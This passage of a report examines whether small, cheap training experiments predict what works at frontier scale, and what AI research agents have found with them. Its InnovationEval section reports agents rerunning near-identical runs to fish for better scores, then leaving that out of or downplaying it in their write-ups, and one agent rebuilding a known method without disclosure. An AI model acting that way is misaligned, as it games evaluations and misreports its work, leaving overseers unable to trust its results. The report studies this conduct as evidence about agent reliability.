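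Suppose that bouncing adds 2 to the loss at the high learning rate and 0.1 at a rate ten times lower. The remaining distance along the valley adds another 1 at the start, and this amount shrinks by 2% per step at the high rate and 0.2% at the low rate. After 10 steps, the loss is about 2.8 at the high rate and 1.1 at the low rate, so the low rate looks much better. If the runs instead last 220 steps, and the high-rate run switches to the low rate for the last 20, its bouncing dies down and it finishes at about 0.15, compared with about 0.75 for the run that used the low rate throughout.

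Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated problem with 1,000 dimensions. Choosing the best learning rate and momentum one step at a time gave a final loss of 63.9, while planning them for all 250 steps gave 4.25. They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, a learning-rate schedule chosen for its results at 100 steps left the training loss more than a thousand times higher than a schedule chosen for the full run did. The network's error rates differed less.

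The bias in their simulated problem required both noise and uneven slopes. When they removed the noise, choosing one step at a time worked as well as planning ahead. They suggest that larger batches, which reduce noise, or optimizers that even out the slopes might make short tests more reliable.

Recent language-model experiments show similar reversals. When Wen and colleagues compared optimizers, the loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Their experiment log, *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, notes that weight decay raises the loss early on but improves the final result. Hyperball also starts slightly behind and overtakes later. Successive halving could discard any of these improvements in its early rounds, and an AI agent working under a short time limit has an incentive to choose settings that do well only early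 in training.

Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs. A lab that wants a shorter test should therefore compress the whole learning-rate schedule into it instead of stopping a long run partway.

#### Predicting the longer run

Even a properly finished short run can make the wrong setting look best if the ideal value depends on the length of training. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) studied warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its peak. At high peak rates, a longer warm-up was worse early in training and better later. For runs of 128,000 steps, the best warm-ups they found lasted 30,000 to 50,000 steps, much longer than many labs use.

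To fix this, they fitted a formula for how loss depends on both warm-up and training length to the first 32,000 steps, then used it to choose the warm-up for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warm-up gave a loss only 0.0016 above that of the best warm-up tested, compared with 0.0138 for a fixed warm-up of about 1,000 steps. The short runs contained enough information to choose a good warm-up, but simply copying the one that did best in them would not have used it. These models had at most 350 million parameters, and the longest runs were only four times the length used for fitting.

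### Effects that small models do not show

Some benefits and problems are too small to notice in a small model, or don't occur there at all. One example is the memory saved by multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019. When a language model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in each of its attention heads, the components that decide which earlier tokens are relevant. Multi-query attention makes all the heads in a layer share one pair of lists per token.

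A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer stores about 2.6 megabytes per token if each head keeps two lists of 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes 262 gigabytes. Sharing one pair of lists among all the heads in a layer reduces this to about 4 gigabytes. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and lists of 64 numbers needs only 37 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens, so sharing saves little memory. Sharing can also make the loss slightly worse, in which case a lab that ranked ideas by the loss of small models would reject it. The lab could calculate the saving for the large model from its design, without a training run.

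The benefits of large batches are harder to calculate. Large training runs process a lot of text at each step so that many chips can work at the same time. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW quickly becomes unstable and stops benefiting as batches grow, while Muon works much better with large batches. The paper tests Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model, using batches two and three times as large as those in the original AdamW run. A small experiment with small batches would not show this advantage.

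#### Reproducing instabilities on purpose

Large training runs sometimes fail with settings that worked well for smaller models. One cause is growth in attention scores, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. If the scores become extremely large, almost all the weight goes to a single token and training breaks down. Researchers encountered this in an image model with 22 billion parameters.

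*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the failure in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. Rescaling the inputs to the attention scores, which had worked for the large model, worked equally well for the small ones. It allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to train at a learning rate of 0.3.

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure. They tracked the largest attention score as models grew and noticed that every run in which it exceeded about 10,000 had failed. The trend suggested that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model at that rate, it failed.

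The same approach revealed a less familiar problem with the Adam optimizer. Adam uses gradients to work out how to change each weight. It divides by a measure of recent gradients, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. As models grew, the gradients shrank to about the size of the usual constant, 10⁻⁸, which made the updates too small. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

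These results are encouraging for small-scale research because the small models showed early signs of problems that were not visible in their final loss. But the researchers had to know which internal quantity to measure, and they learned the danger level for attention scores from runs that failed. They also studied failures that build up slowly, rather than sudden spikes in the loss.

#### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

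Small models score at or near chance on many difficult benchmarks, while larger ones do well. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is missing in small models and appears in larger ones. König and colleagues point out that, by definition, nobody can study an emergent behaviour in models too small to show it.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these sudden jumps are artefacts of measurement. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the benchmark gives no credit unless all ten are right. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, it solves about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per token it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly on the benchmark, although the model's accuracy per token improved steadily. A lab that measured accuracy per token could have anticipated the improvement.

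Other researchers dispute that this explains every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even with smoother measures. In DataDecide, measuring the probability of the correct answer helped on some benchmarks but not on others. Better measurement makes small experiments useful in more cases, but a lab has to check for each task whether the smoother measure predicts the result it cares about.

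#### Reinforcement learning on weak models

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. DeepSeek encountered this limit while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and found no meaningful improvement on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The small models' answers became longer and more repetitive, but not more accurate. The method worked when the team moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

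Other groups soon got results from smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes successes with models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already been distilled from R1, meaning trained on its answers, so it started with some of R1's ability. But several groups also succeeded with 7-billion-parameter models that had not been distilled from R1. The minimum size therefore depends on the starting model and the training method, so DeepSeek's early failures don't establish a fixed threshold.

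Some reported successes did not hold up. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested several models made by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. One team had reported gains of 10–15%, but the new tests showed no statistically significant improvement. Of the models tested, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

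Distillation can make small models useful for testing later ideas about reinforcement learning. But it requires a capable large model, so it would not have helped a lab discover that reinforcement learning could produce one.

### Improvements that interfere with each other

A lab usually wants to combine many improvements. If five changes each have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 when tested separately, multiplying the gains gives 1.61. The real combined gain will be smaller if some of the changes solve the same problem.

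Wortsman and colleagues found an example of this overlap. Several techniques, including a longer warm-up, can make training less sensitive to the learning rate. Once the researchers had added their two main remedies for instability, the other techniques usually did little to widen the range of stable learning rates, although they still affected performance within that range. Testing each technique on the original recipe would have overstated their combined benefit.

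Interactions between training settings can also change which method does best. Topollai and Choromanska found that some high learning rates looked bad with a short warm-up but became competitive with a longer one. Wen and colleagues found that Muon did better than Mars, a variant of AdamW, while another group had found the opposite. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains much of the disagreement. The other group's most thorough tests used no more than 100,000 tokens per step, which favours optimizers that average out noise, such as Mars, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

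Datasets interact with training settings too, as in the reversal between the two versions of DCLM. Wang and colleagues think that labs should eventually optimize data and training settings together. They regard their own very low learning rates as a stopgap.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten optional changes produce 1,024 possible recipes. A lab can instead train one model with all ten changes and ten more that each leave out one. These 11 runs show how much each change contributes when the others are present. If two changes do the same job, leaving out either makes no difference, so the lab should remove one and test again before removing the other. Researchers seem to lack direct measurements of how often separately discovered improvements fail to add up. It is also unclear how well interactions in small models predict those in large ones.

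### Checking small runs against larger ones

A lab can apply remedies for most of these failures at small scale, but it needs larger runs to confirm that the remedies worked. König and colleagues explain why by distinguishing several kinds of validity. Repeated small runs can show that a result isn't due to chance, and a comparison that holds everything else constant can show that the change caused the improvement. Neither establishes external validity, which here means that the improvement will be the same in a different model. On this view, a scaling law is a claim about external validity, so anyone who announces one has to test it with larger runs.

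A good fit to small runs doesn't show that the trend will continue at larger scales, because many different curves fit the same points and diverge only beyond them. A lab can test its extrapolation by leaving the largest runs it can afford out of the fit and checking whether the smaller runs predict them. If they do, the method worked up to that size, but extending it by another factor of 1,000 still assumes that nothing new happens in between.

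Testing at full scale removes that assumption, but a lab can run only a few such tests. Suppose small runs correctly predict the better of two recipes in all ten full-scale comparisons. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Those ten comparisons take 11 full-scale runs if they share a baseline. Thirty correct predictions out of thirty would lower the limit to about 10% but require 31 runs. Even then, the result would apply only to ideas similar to those tested.

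## Whether past advances could have been found at small scale

The history of language models is also evidence about how much small experiments can find. If the advances behind today's models showed up in small experiments, a lab limited to such experiments could have found them. An improvement can become far more valuable with scale and still be obvious in a tiny model. Much of the debate is about whether the advances were scale-dependent, which is a separate question from whether they were visible at small scale. A lab screening ideas only needs the small test to show that an idea is worth trying at a larger scale.

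| | Gain grows with scale | Gain stays level or shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see in a small test | The Transformer, compared with the LSTM | Rotary position encoding |
| Hard to see in a small test | The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute | A new learning-rate schedule |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that rotary position encoding, which encodes how far apart two tokens are, made a model with 3.6 million parameters about 44% more efficient than the original Transformer's method did. Much larger models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 still use it. Switching between common learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%, which is under half a percent of the reducible loss. A small run can easily miss an effect of that size, but a lab would lose little as a result.

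The Chinchilla rule, Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and training text, would have been harder to find at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula by which the correction yields almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of about 3.4-fold at 10²² and about 7.3-fold at 10²³. A lab that compared the two rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore have seen no reason to switch. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the correction took until 2022 partly for this reason, and partly because finding it required an expensive set of runs. Even so, Hoffmann and colleagues found it without a frontier-scale run, by fitting curves to smaller runs of different sizes, which revealed a trend that a comparison at a single size would have hidden.

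Advances like the Chinchilla rule support the bottleneck objection, so the strength of that objection depends on how much past progress came from them.

### The Transformer's lead over the LSTM

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out where this gain came from. They first replaced the components of a small modern Transformer, one at a time, with older versions. Every component's gain was under fourfold, and most were much smaller. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but the four together gave only a 1.33-fold gain.

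They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. On these curves, this multiple grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

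Extending the curves gives a lead of about 77-fold at the compute of leading models in 2017. By 2023, the total gain from all the changes considered is 3,360-fold. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide up gains that multiply. If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was the growing benefit of these two changes as companies bought more compute.

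The 3,360 estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the calculation extrapolates the curves five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. In an earlier version of the paper, the total was 6,930 for 2023 and over 20,000 for 2025.

The calculation also leaves out better training data, and it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant gain of at most twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies that estimate gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, both still growing. The estimates differ, but both suggest that scale-dependence matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues concluded.

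#### What a small lab would have seen

For testing ideas with little compute, the small end of the curves matters more than the large end. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one H100 at full speed could finish a run that shows the Transformer's eightfold lead in about a second. The Transformer was therefore one of the easiest inventions in the study to notice, even though it was the most scale-dependent. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip that went on sale in 2017.

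This result depended on tuning the LSTM well. Recipes from 2017 used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which matches the Transformer's entire lead at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling up LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

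Mistakes like this can hide a real advance in a small test. Forethought points out that such mistakes matter less at large scale, because with today's compute even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. A lab that relies on small runs therefore needs more skill in setting them up, or more runs to tune both methods in each comparison.

The researchers who invented the Transformer used little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training all the models in the original 2017 paper, including those that tested variations on the design, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The team used one machine with eight P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 at full speed could do the same work in about 11 hours. The total is at most 1/250,000 of Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4o.

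This is good evidence that a small lab could have recognised the Transformer's value once someone had proposed it. It is weaker evidence that small tests generally identify the best ideas, because everyone now knows which design succeeded. Researchers in 2017 had many other proposals, some of which may have looked just as good in small tests but failed later.

### Whether the largest gains needed large-scale compute

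*LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It sorts past advances into two classes. "Compute-independent" advances give similar gains at any scale. "Compute-dependent" advances give large gains at high compute but do little or nothing at small scale, or even make the model worse. The paper classifies rotary encoding, layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range) and FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention) as compute-independent. It classifies the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

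The team tested some of these advances on small versions of GPT-2. The three compute-independent advances together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, the compute-dependent advance they managed to test properly, gave a 0.91-fold change, slightly worse than no change. Josephson, a member of the team, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On this view, an AI company with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find the next big advance.

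Foley and colleagues' classification is doubtful, especially for the Transformer, their main example of a gain that supposedly needs large-scale compute. They estimate its gain at 10- to 50-fold by comparing the compute used to train translation systems in the 2017 paper. In one comparison, the base Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a rival took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. But their own small GPT-2 run took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, judging by the running time and chip use they report, so the base Transformer run was slightly smaller than their small-scale test.

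They have some evidence for putting the Transformer in the second class, citing earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes. But Gundlach and colleagues found Transformers more efficient at every size they tested. If their fitted curves also hold at smaller sizes, LSTMs would be more efficient only below about 10¹³ FLOP, which is too little compute for any useful experiment. That threshold could be higher for another task or a less carefully tuned Transformer.

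The other compute-dependent examples provide little evidence about how well small tests work. The team could not fit a mixture-of-experts model into their small setup, and they dropped sparse attention because they had trouble implementing it. Multi-query attention saves memory, so there was no reason to expect it to lower training loss at any size.

Even the advances classed as compute-independent may not give the same gain at every scale. In the revised paper, their combined gain was 3.48-fold for a model with about 50 million parameters but only 1.80-fold at 110 million. (Josephson gives the size of the test model as about 165 million.) Two sizes, with training runs that stopped early, are too few to establish a trend, but the gain should have stayed about the same and instead nearly halved. FlashAttention reduced training time by about a quarter but scored below 1 on the team's measure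 of compute, because the measure counted the chip's busier operation as extra compute.

#### How small is small enough

Davidson argues that progress has not depended on a constant supply of near-frontier runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means something different at the leading labs. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with training GPT-4, but far beyond what most independent researchers can afford. Experiments of that size are probably informative enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas.

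This reply is a large concession. If mid-sized experiments are enough, a lab doesn't need a frontier-scale run for each idea, and the remaining question is whether it needs one chip or several hundred. That number still determines how many ideas the lab can test.

Mixture-of-experts is classed as a compute-dependent advance, but researchers did not need frontier-scale experiments to see its value. The general idea dates from the early 1990s, and a practical version for language models, built on LSTMs, appeared in 2017. Foley and colleagues accept this early work as evidence that the idea is not extremely compute-dependent. The 2017 experiments found benefits similar to those of the later Switch Transformer, whose smallest tests used about a thousand times as much compute per token. The largest gains still came at high compute.

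### How much compute published innovations used

Barnett compiled a longer list of 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, then added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the papers would still have been possible if their compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible if each research team had been limited to eight H100s.

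| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

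Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, used the most compute of any innovation on the list. Its experiments still used less than 4% of the low estimate of GPT-4o's compute.

However, the "half" figure overstates how often small training runs were enough. Thirteen of the 36 innovations are faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, such as splitting a model across many chips. Testing these didn't require training a model, though measuring the speed sometimes required a lot of hardware. Of the other 23, only seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and the most recent of those seven is rotary encoding, from 2021.

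Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold per year. Researchers may have already found the ideas that were easy to test, or they may have had bigger budgets and used them. Barnett found that experiments used more compute when teams had more hardware, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Over a similar period, the compute of frontier models grew about 4.2-fold per year, according to Epoch AI figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The typical published innovation therefore took more compute each year, but a smaller fraction of the compute of a frontier run.

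Barnett's totals could be too low or too high as estimates of the compute needed to find an idea. They omit failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and many of the later runs that confirmed an idea at scale, so finding the idea from scratch might take far more compute than the published total. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it, and a team under a strict cap would probably have used smaller models and stopped bad runs sooner.

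A more basic problem is that the list contains only ideas that succeeded. It omits ideas that researchers abandoned after a small test but that would have been excellent at full scale, and ideas that looked good in small tests but later failed. To estimate the screening correlation c, a lab would need data on both kinds of failure, from a record of everything it tested and at least some full-scale runs of ideas it would normally reject. The published record shows that researchers found many valuable ideas with modest compute, but it doesn't show what share of all valuable ideas they found.

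### Better data or better models

Most of this evidence concerns changes to models and training methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared such changes with improvements in training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. They trained many combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model's loss depends partly on how closely the test text resembles its training data.

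At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of data improvements gave a 12.0-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold for model improvements. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on much more of the web, and their developers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Data and model improvements mostly worked independently, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

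The 3.7-fold gain doesn't include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-2, the 2019 starting point, was already a Transformer. It is larger than the 1.33-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues found for four later improvements, but Patel and Han included more changes, used far more compute and measured benchmark scores instead of loss. Byrnes guesses that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have produced less than a 10-fold gain in total. All three estimates suggest that model improvements since the Transformer have saved much less compute than people often assume.

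Byrnes makes a rough check using nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests this 600-fold reduction might break down into 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips and 6-fold from cheaper hardware. The breakdown is a guess, but it also attributes more of the reduction to data than to algorithms.

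#### What this means for cheap tests

Small-scale research looks more promising if data accounts for much of past progress. The 12-fold gain was visible in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which take one H100 about three hours at full speed. Small runs also rank datasets fairly reliably. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could test by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

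But some of the gain from filtering data may disappear at larger scale. Small models have little capacity, so they do better when trained on only the best text. Large models can absorb much more, including text of lower quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Some evidence points the other way. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed 10-fold gain for DCLM, a carefully filtered dataset, in a study with runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most common web datasets in that study were within threefold of one another.

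Part of the problem is that filtering leaves less text. If a full-scale run needs 10 trillion tokens and a strict filter leaves only 1 trillion, the model has to train on the filtered text ten times, and that repetition can hurt more than the filtering helps. A proxy run that needs only 10 billion tokens would never repeat any, so it would make the strict filter look better than it is at full scale. A lab can reproduce the repetition by training the proxy ten times on only 1 billion filtered tokens. It would still have to test several model sizes to find out whether larger models benefit less from the filter.

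Small tests also can't create the training data. Some of the improvement came from collecting more of the web, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on material written by experts and on tasks for reinforcement learning. Distillation can reduce compute a lot, but only after someone has trained the stronger model. Epoch AI describes an early example in which a distilled version of BERT kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

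Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. In their view, its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible by preventing instabilities and limiting memory use and training time. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of this benefit, because runs that small rarely have those problems. Researchers can reproduce some of the problems in small models, as Wortsman and colleagues did, but usually only after seeing them in a large run.

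## What AI research agents have found with cheap experiments

The third premise of the case for cheap experiments is that AI agents can come up with good ideas, test them and interpret the results correctly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) only tested whether agents could reproduce 19 improvements that people had already made, with optional hints. A year later, agents were running hundreds or thousands of small experiments of their own.

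### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent works on the training of a language model overnight without supervision. The blogger adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes how it works. A person writes the instructions, along with a file that prepares the data and scores the models. The agent may not touch that file. It may edit only one other, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It then repeats four steps:

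1. Change something in the file.
2. Train a model for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure the model's loss on validation text, which is text kept out of training.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and undo it if not.

One chip can run about a hundred of these experiments in a night. In Karpathy's best-known session, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. That is about one experiment every four minutes, so some runs must have been shorter than five minutes or run in parallel. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a model twice as deep, which cut the time it took to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

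This was a real test of transfer, because the agent had not tuned the deeper model and skilled people had already been improving the code for months. But the gap in scale was small, and even the larger run was tiny by frontier standards. Eight H100s at full speed could do about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 1.8 hours, which is at most about 1/200,000 of Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o. Because the 20 changes were measured together on the larger model, the result also doesn't show how many of them helped. A few could have produced the improvement while several did nothing.

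Karpathy expects AI companies to use the same loop as a first screen. Agents would tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

### What a five-minute limit rewards

In another session, according to its published log, the agent reduced the validation loss by 2.82% in 10.5 hours on one H100. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, which shows how the time limit influenced what the agent found.

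Suppose a chip can process 400 million tokens in five minutes. The model gets 800 updates with batches of 500,000 tokens and 1,600 with batches of 250,000. The smaller batches make each update noisier, but a model that is still improving quickly benefits more from extra updates than from precise ones. In a long run the model gets plenty of updates either way, so the noise matters more and halving the batch may help less or even do harm. This is the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described for learning rates.

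The agent also settled on a model with nine layers. Extra layers make every update slower, so the best depth depends on the chip's speed and how much training fits into five minutes. A lab could limit tokens or FLOP instead of minutes, but then the agent would gain nothing by making the code run faster. A safer option would be to keep the time limit and retest settings such as batch size and depth at two or three longer durations.

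Another gain from the same session looks more likely to last. The agent noticed that one group of parameters, the value embeddings, lacked regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from relying on extreme parameter values. People had overlooked this omission for months. Regularisation such as weight decay often helps only late in training, so a five-minute test is more likely to underestimate the benefit of this change than to exaggerate it.

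### Ten thousand runs on one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to under two. A human contributor invented the Muon optimizer for this contest, and it is now used in frontier models, so ideas from the contest can matter at much larger scale.

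One track of the contest counts training steps instead of time, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) let two agents work on this track for two weeks. They completed about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

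In a later comparison of 18 models, the best agent needed 2,726 steps, according to a summary by Plushcap. The claimed human record was by then 2,600 steps, so the agent had closed 82% of the gap between its starting point of 3,290 steps and that record. The leading agents generally used known techniques rather than new ones.

Agents have found less on the main track, which is scored on time. Six models each started from the March 2026 record, a run of about 86 seconds, with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 to spend. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found speedups of about 1% and 1.5% that held up in repeat runs. By a rough estimate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speedup of about 4%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of the agents' speedup, and thought most of their changes were minor adjustments to settings that would be less useful for other models.

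All these results are for the same 124-million-parameter model. They don't show which of the agents' changes would help a larger one.

### Better recipes and new methods

Critics of Karpathy's results told him that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that automatically search for good settings and architectures. Karpathy replied that those methods are far weaker than an agent, which can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. The agents' record so far supports both sides. They can do much more than adjust numbers, but most of their successes combine methods that people had already published.

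Claims that agents have rediscovered known techniques should be treated with caution for the same reason. In a project that adlrocha describes, 35 agents started with a tiny two-layer network and in 17 hours arrived at techniques that human researchers had taken about eight years to formalise. But the language models behind the agents had almost certainly read about those techniques in training.

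#### InnovationEval

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that avoids this problem. It measures whether agents can invent something as good as a method they have never seen. The hidden target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline.

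Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents nonetheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Both agents also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these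 had little effect or already existed.

Later models were trained on more recent data, which probably included SDPO, but they also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original paper's results when Owen and Bye gave it the text.

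The test has only one target so far, SDPO, which was chosen because it had succeeded. Most human teams trying to beat a strong baseline don't produce a method that good either. A fairer measure of the gap would compare how often agents and human researchers succeed with the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours.

#### Athanor

Agents with almost the same amount of compute did far better on a task that rewarded combining known methods. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The agents had to raise its average score on six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and instruction following. They could use public data but could not use a stronger model as a teacher.

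The agents used 3,086 GPU-hours over 104 hours, and the whole project cost about $11,800. They raised the average score from 15.9 to 67.3, while the developer's own post-trained version of the same model scored 66.5. Zhou and colleagues kept a second set of tests secret from the agents. The agents' model scored 48.2 on these and the developer's scored 47.9, so the gain was not specific to the tests the agents had worked on. The developer's two reasoning models still scored higher, and Zhou and colleagues did not try the recipe on a larger model.

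The agents used familiar steps. They trained the model on worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of several models, and then trained the model on its own shortest correct answers.

An agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as most of the tests required. The agent worked out that reinforcement learning hadn't fixed this because the training used randomly sampled answers, which rarely got stuck. It therefore generated a quarter of the training answers by always choosing the most likely token, so that repetitive answers lost points. On a small validation set, the number of answers stuck in loops fell from 86 to 18. With this change and a rebuilt set of training problems, the average score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

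Athanor's results aren't directly comparable with InnovationEval's. Athanor's agents used a newer model, and they started with a model straight out of pretraining, which leaves much more room for easy gains than a strong baseline does. Still, a lab could use agents like these to work on its recipes now, though InnovationEval gives it little reason to expect them to come up with a new method.

#### Transfer to larger models

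Alignment research provides some of the better evidence that agents' findings can carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. Each experiment trained a model for about half an hour on one H200. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, though the gap between a proxy run and a frontier model is much larger than that.

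### Agents that improve the search

Agents can also work on the search procedure. If a better procedure finds more with the same experiments, a lab can discover more with the same chips.

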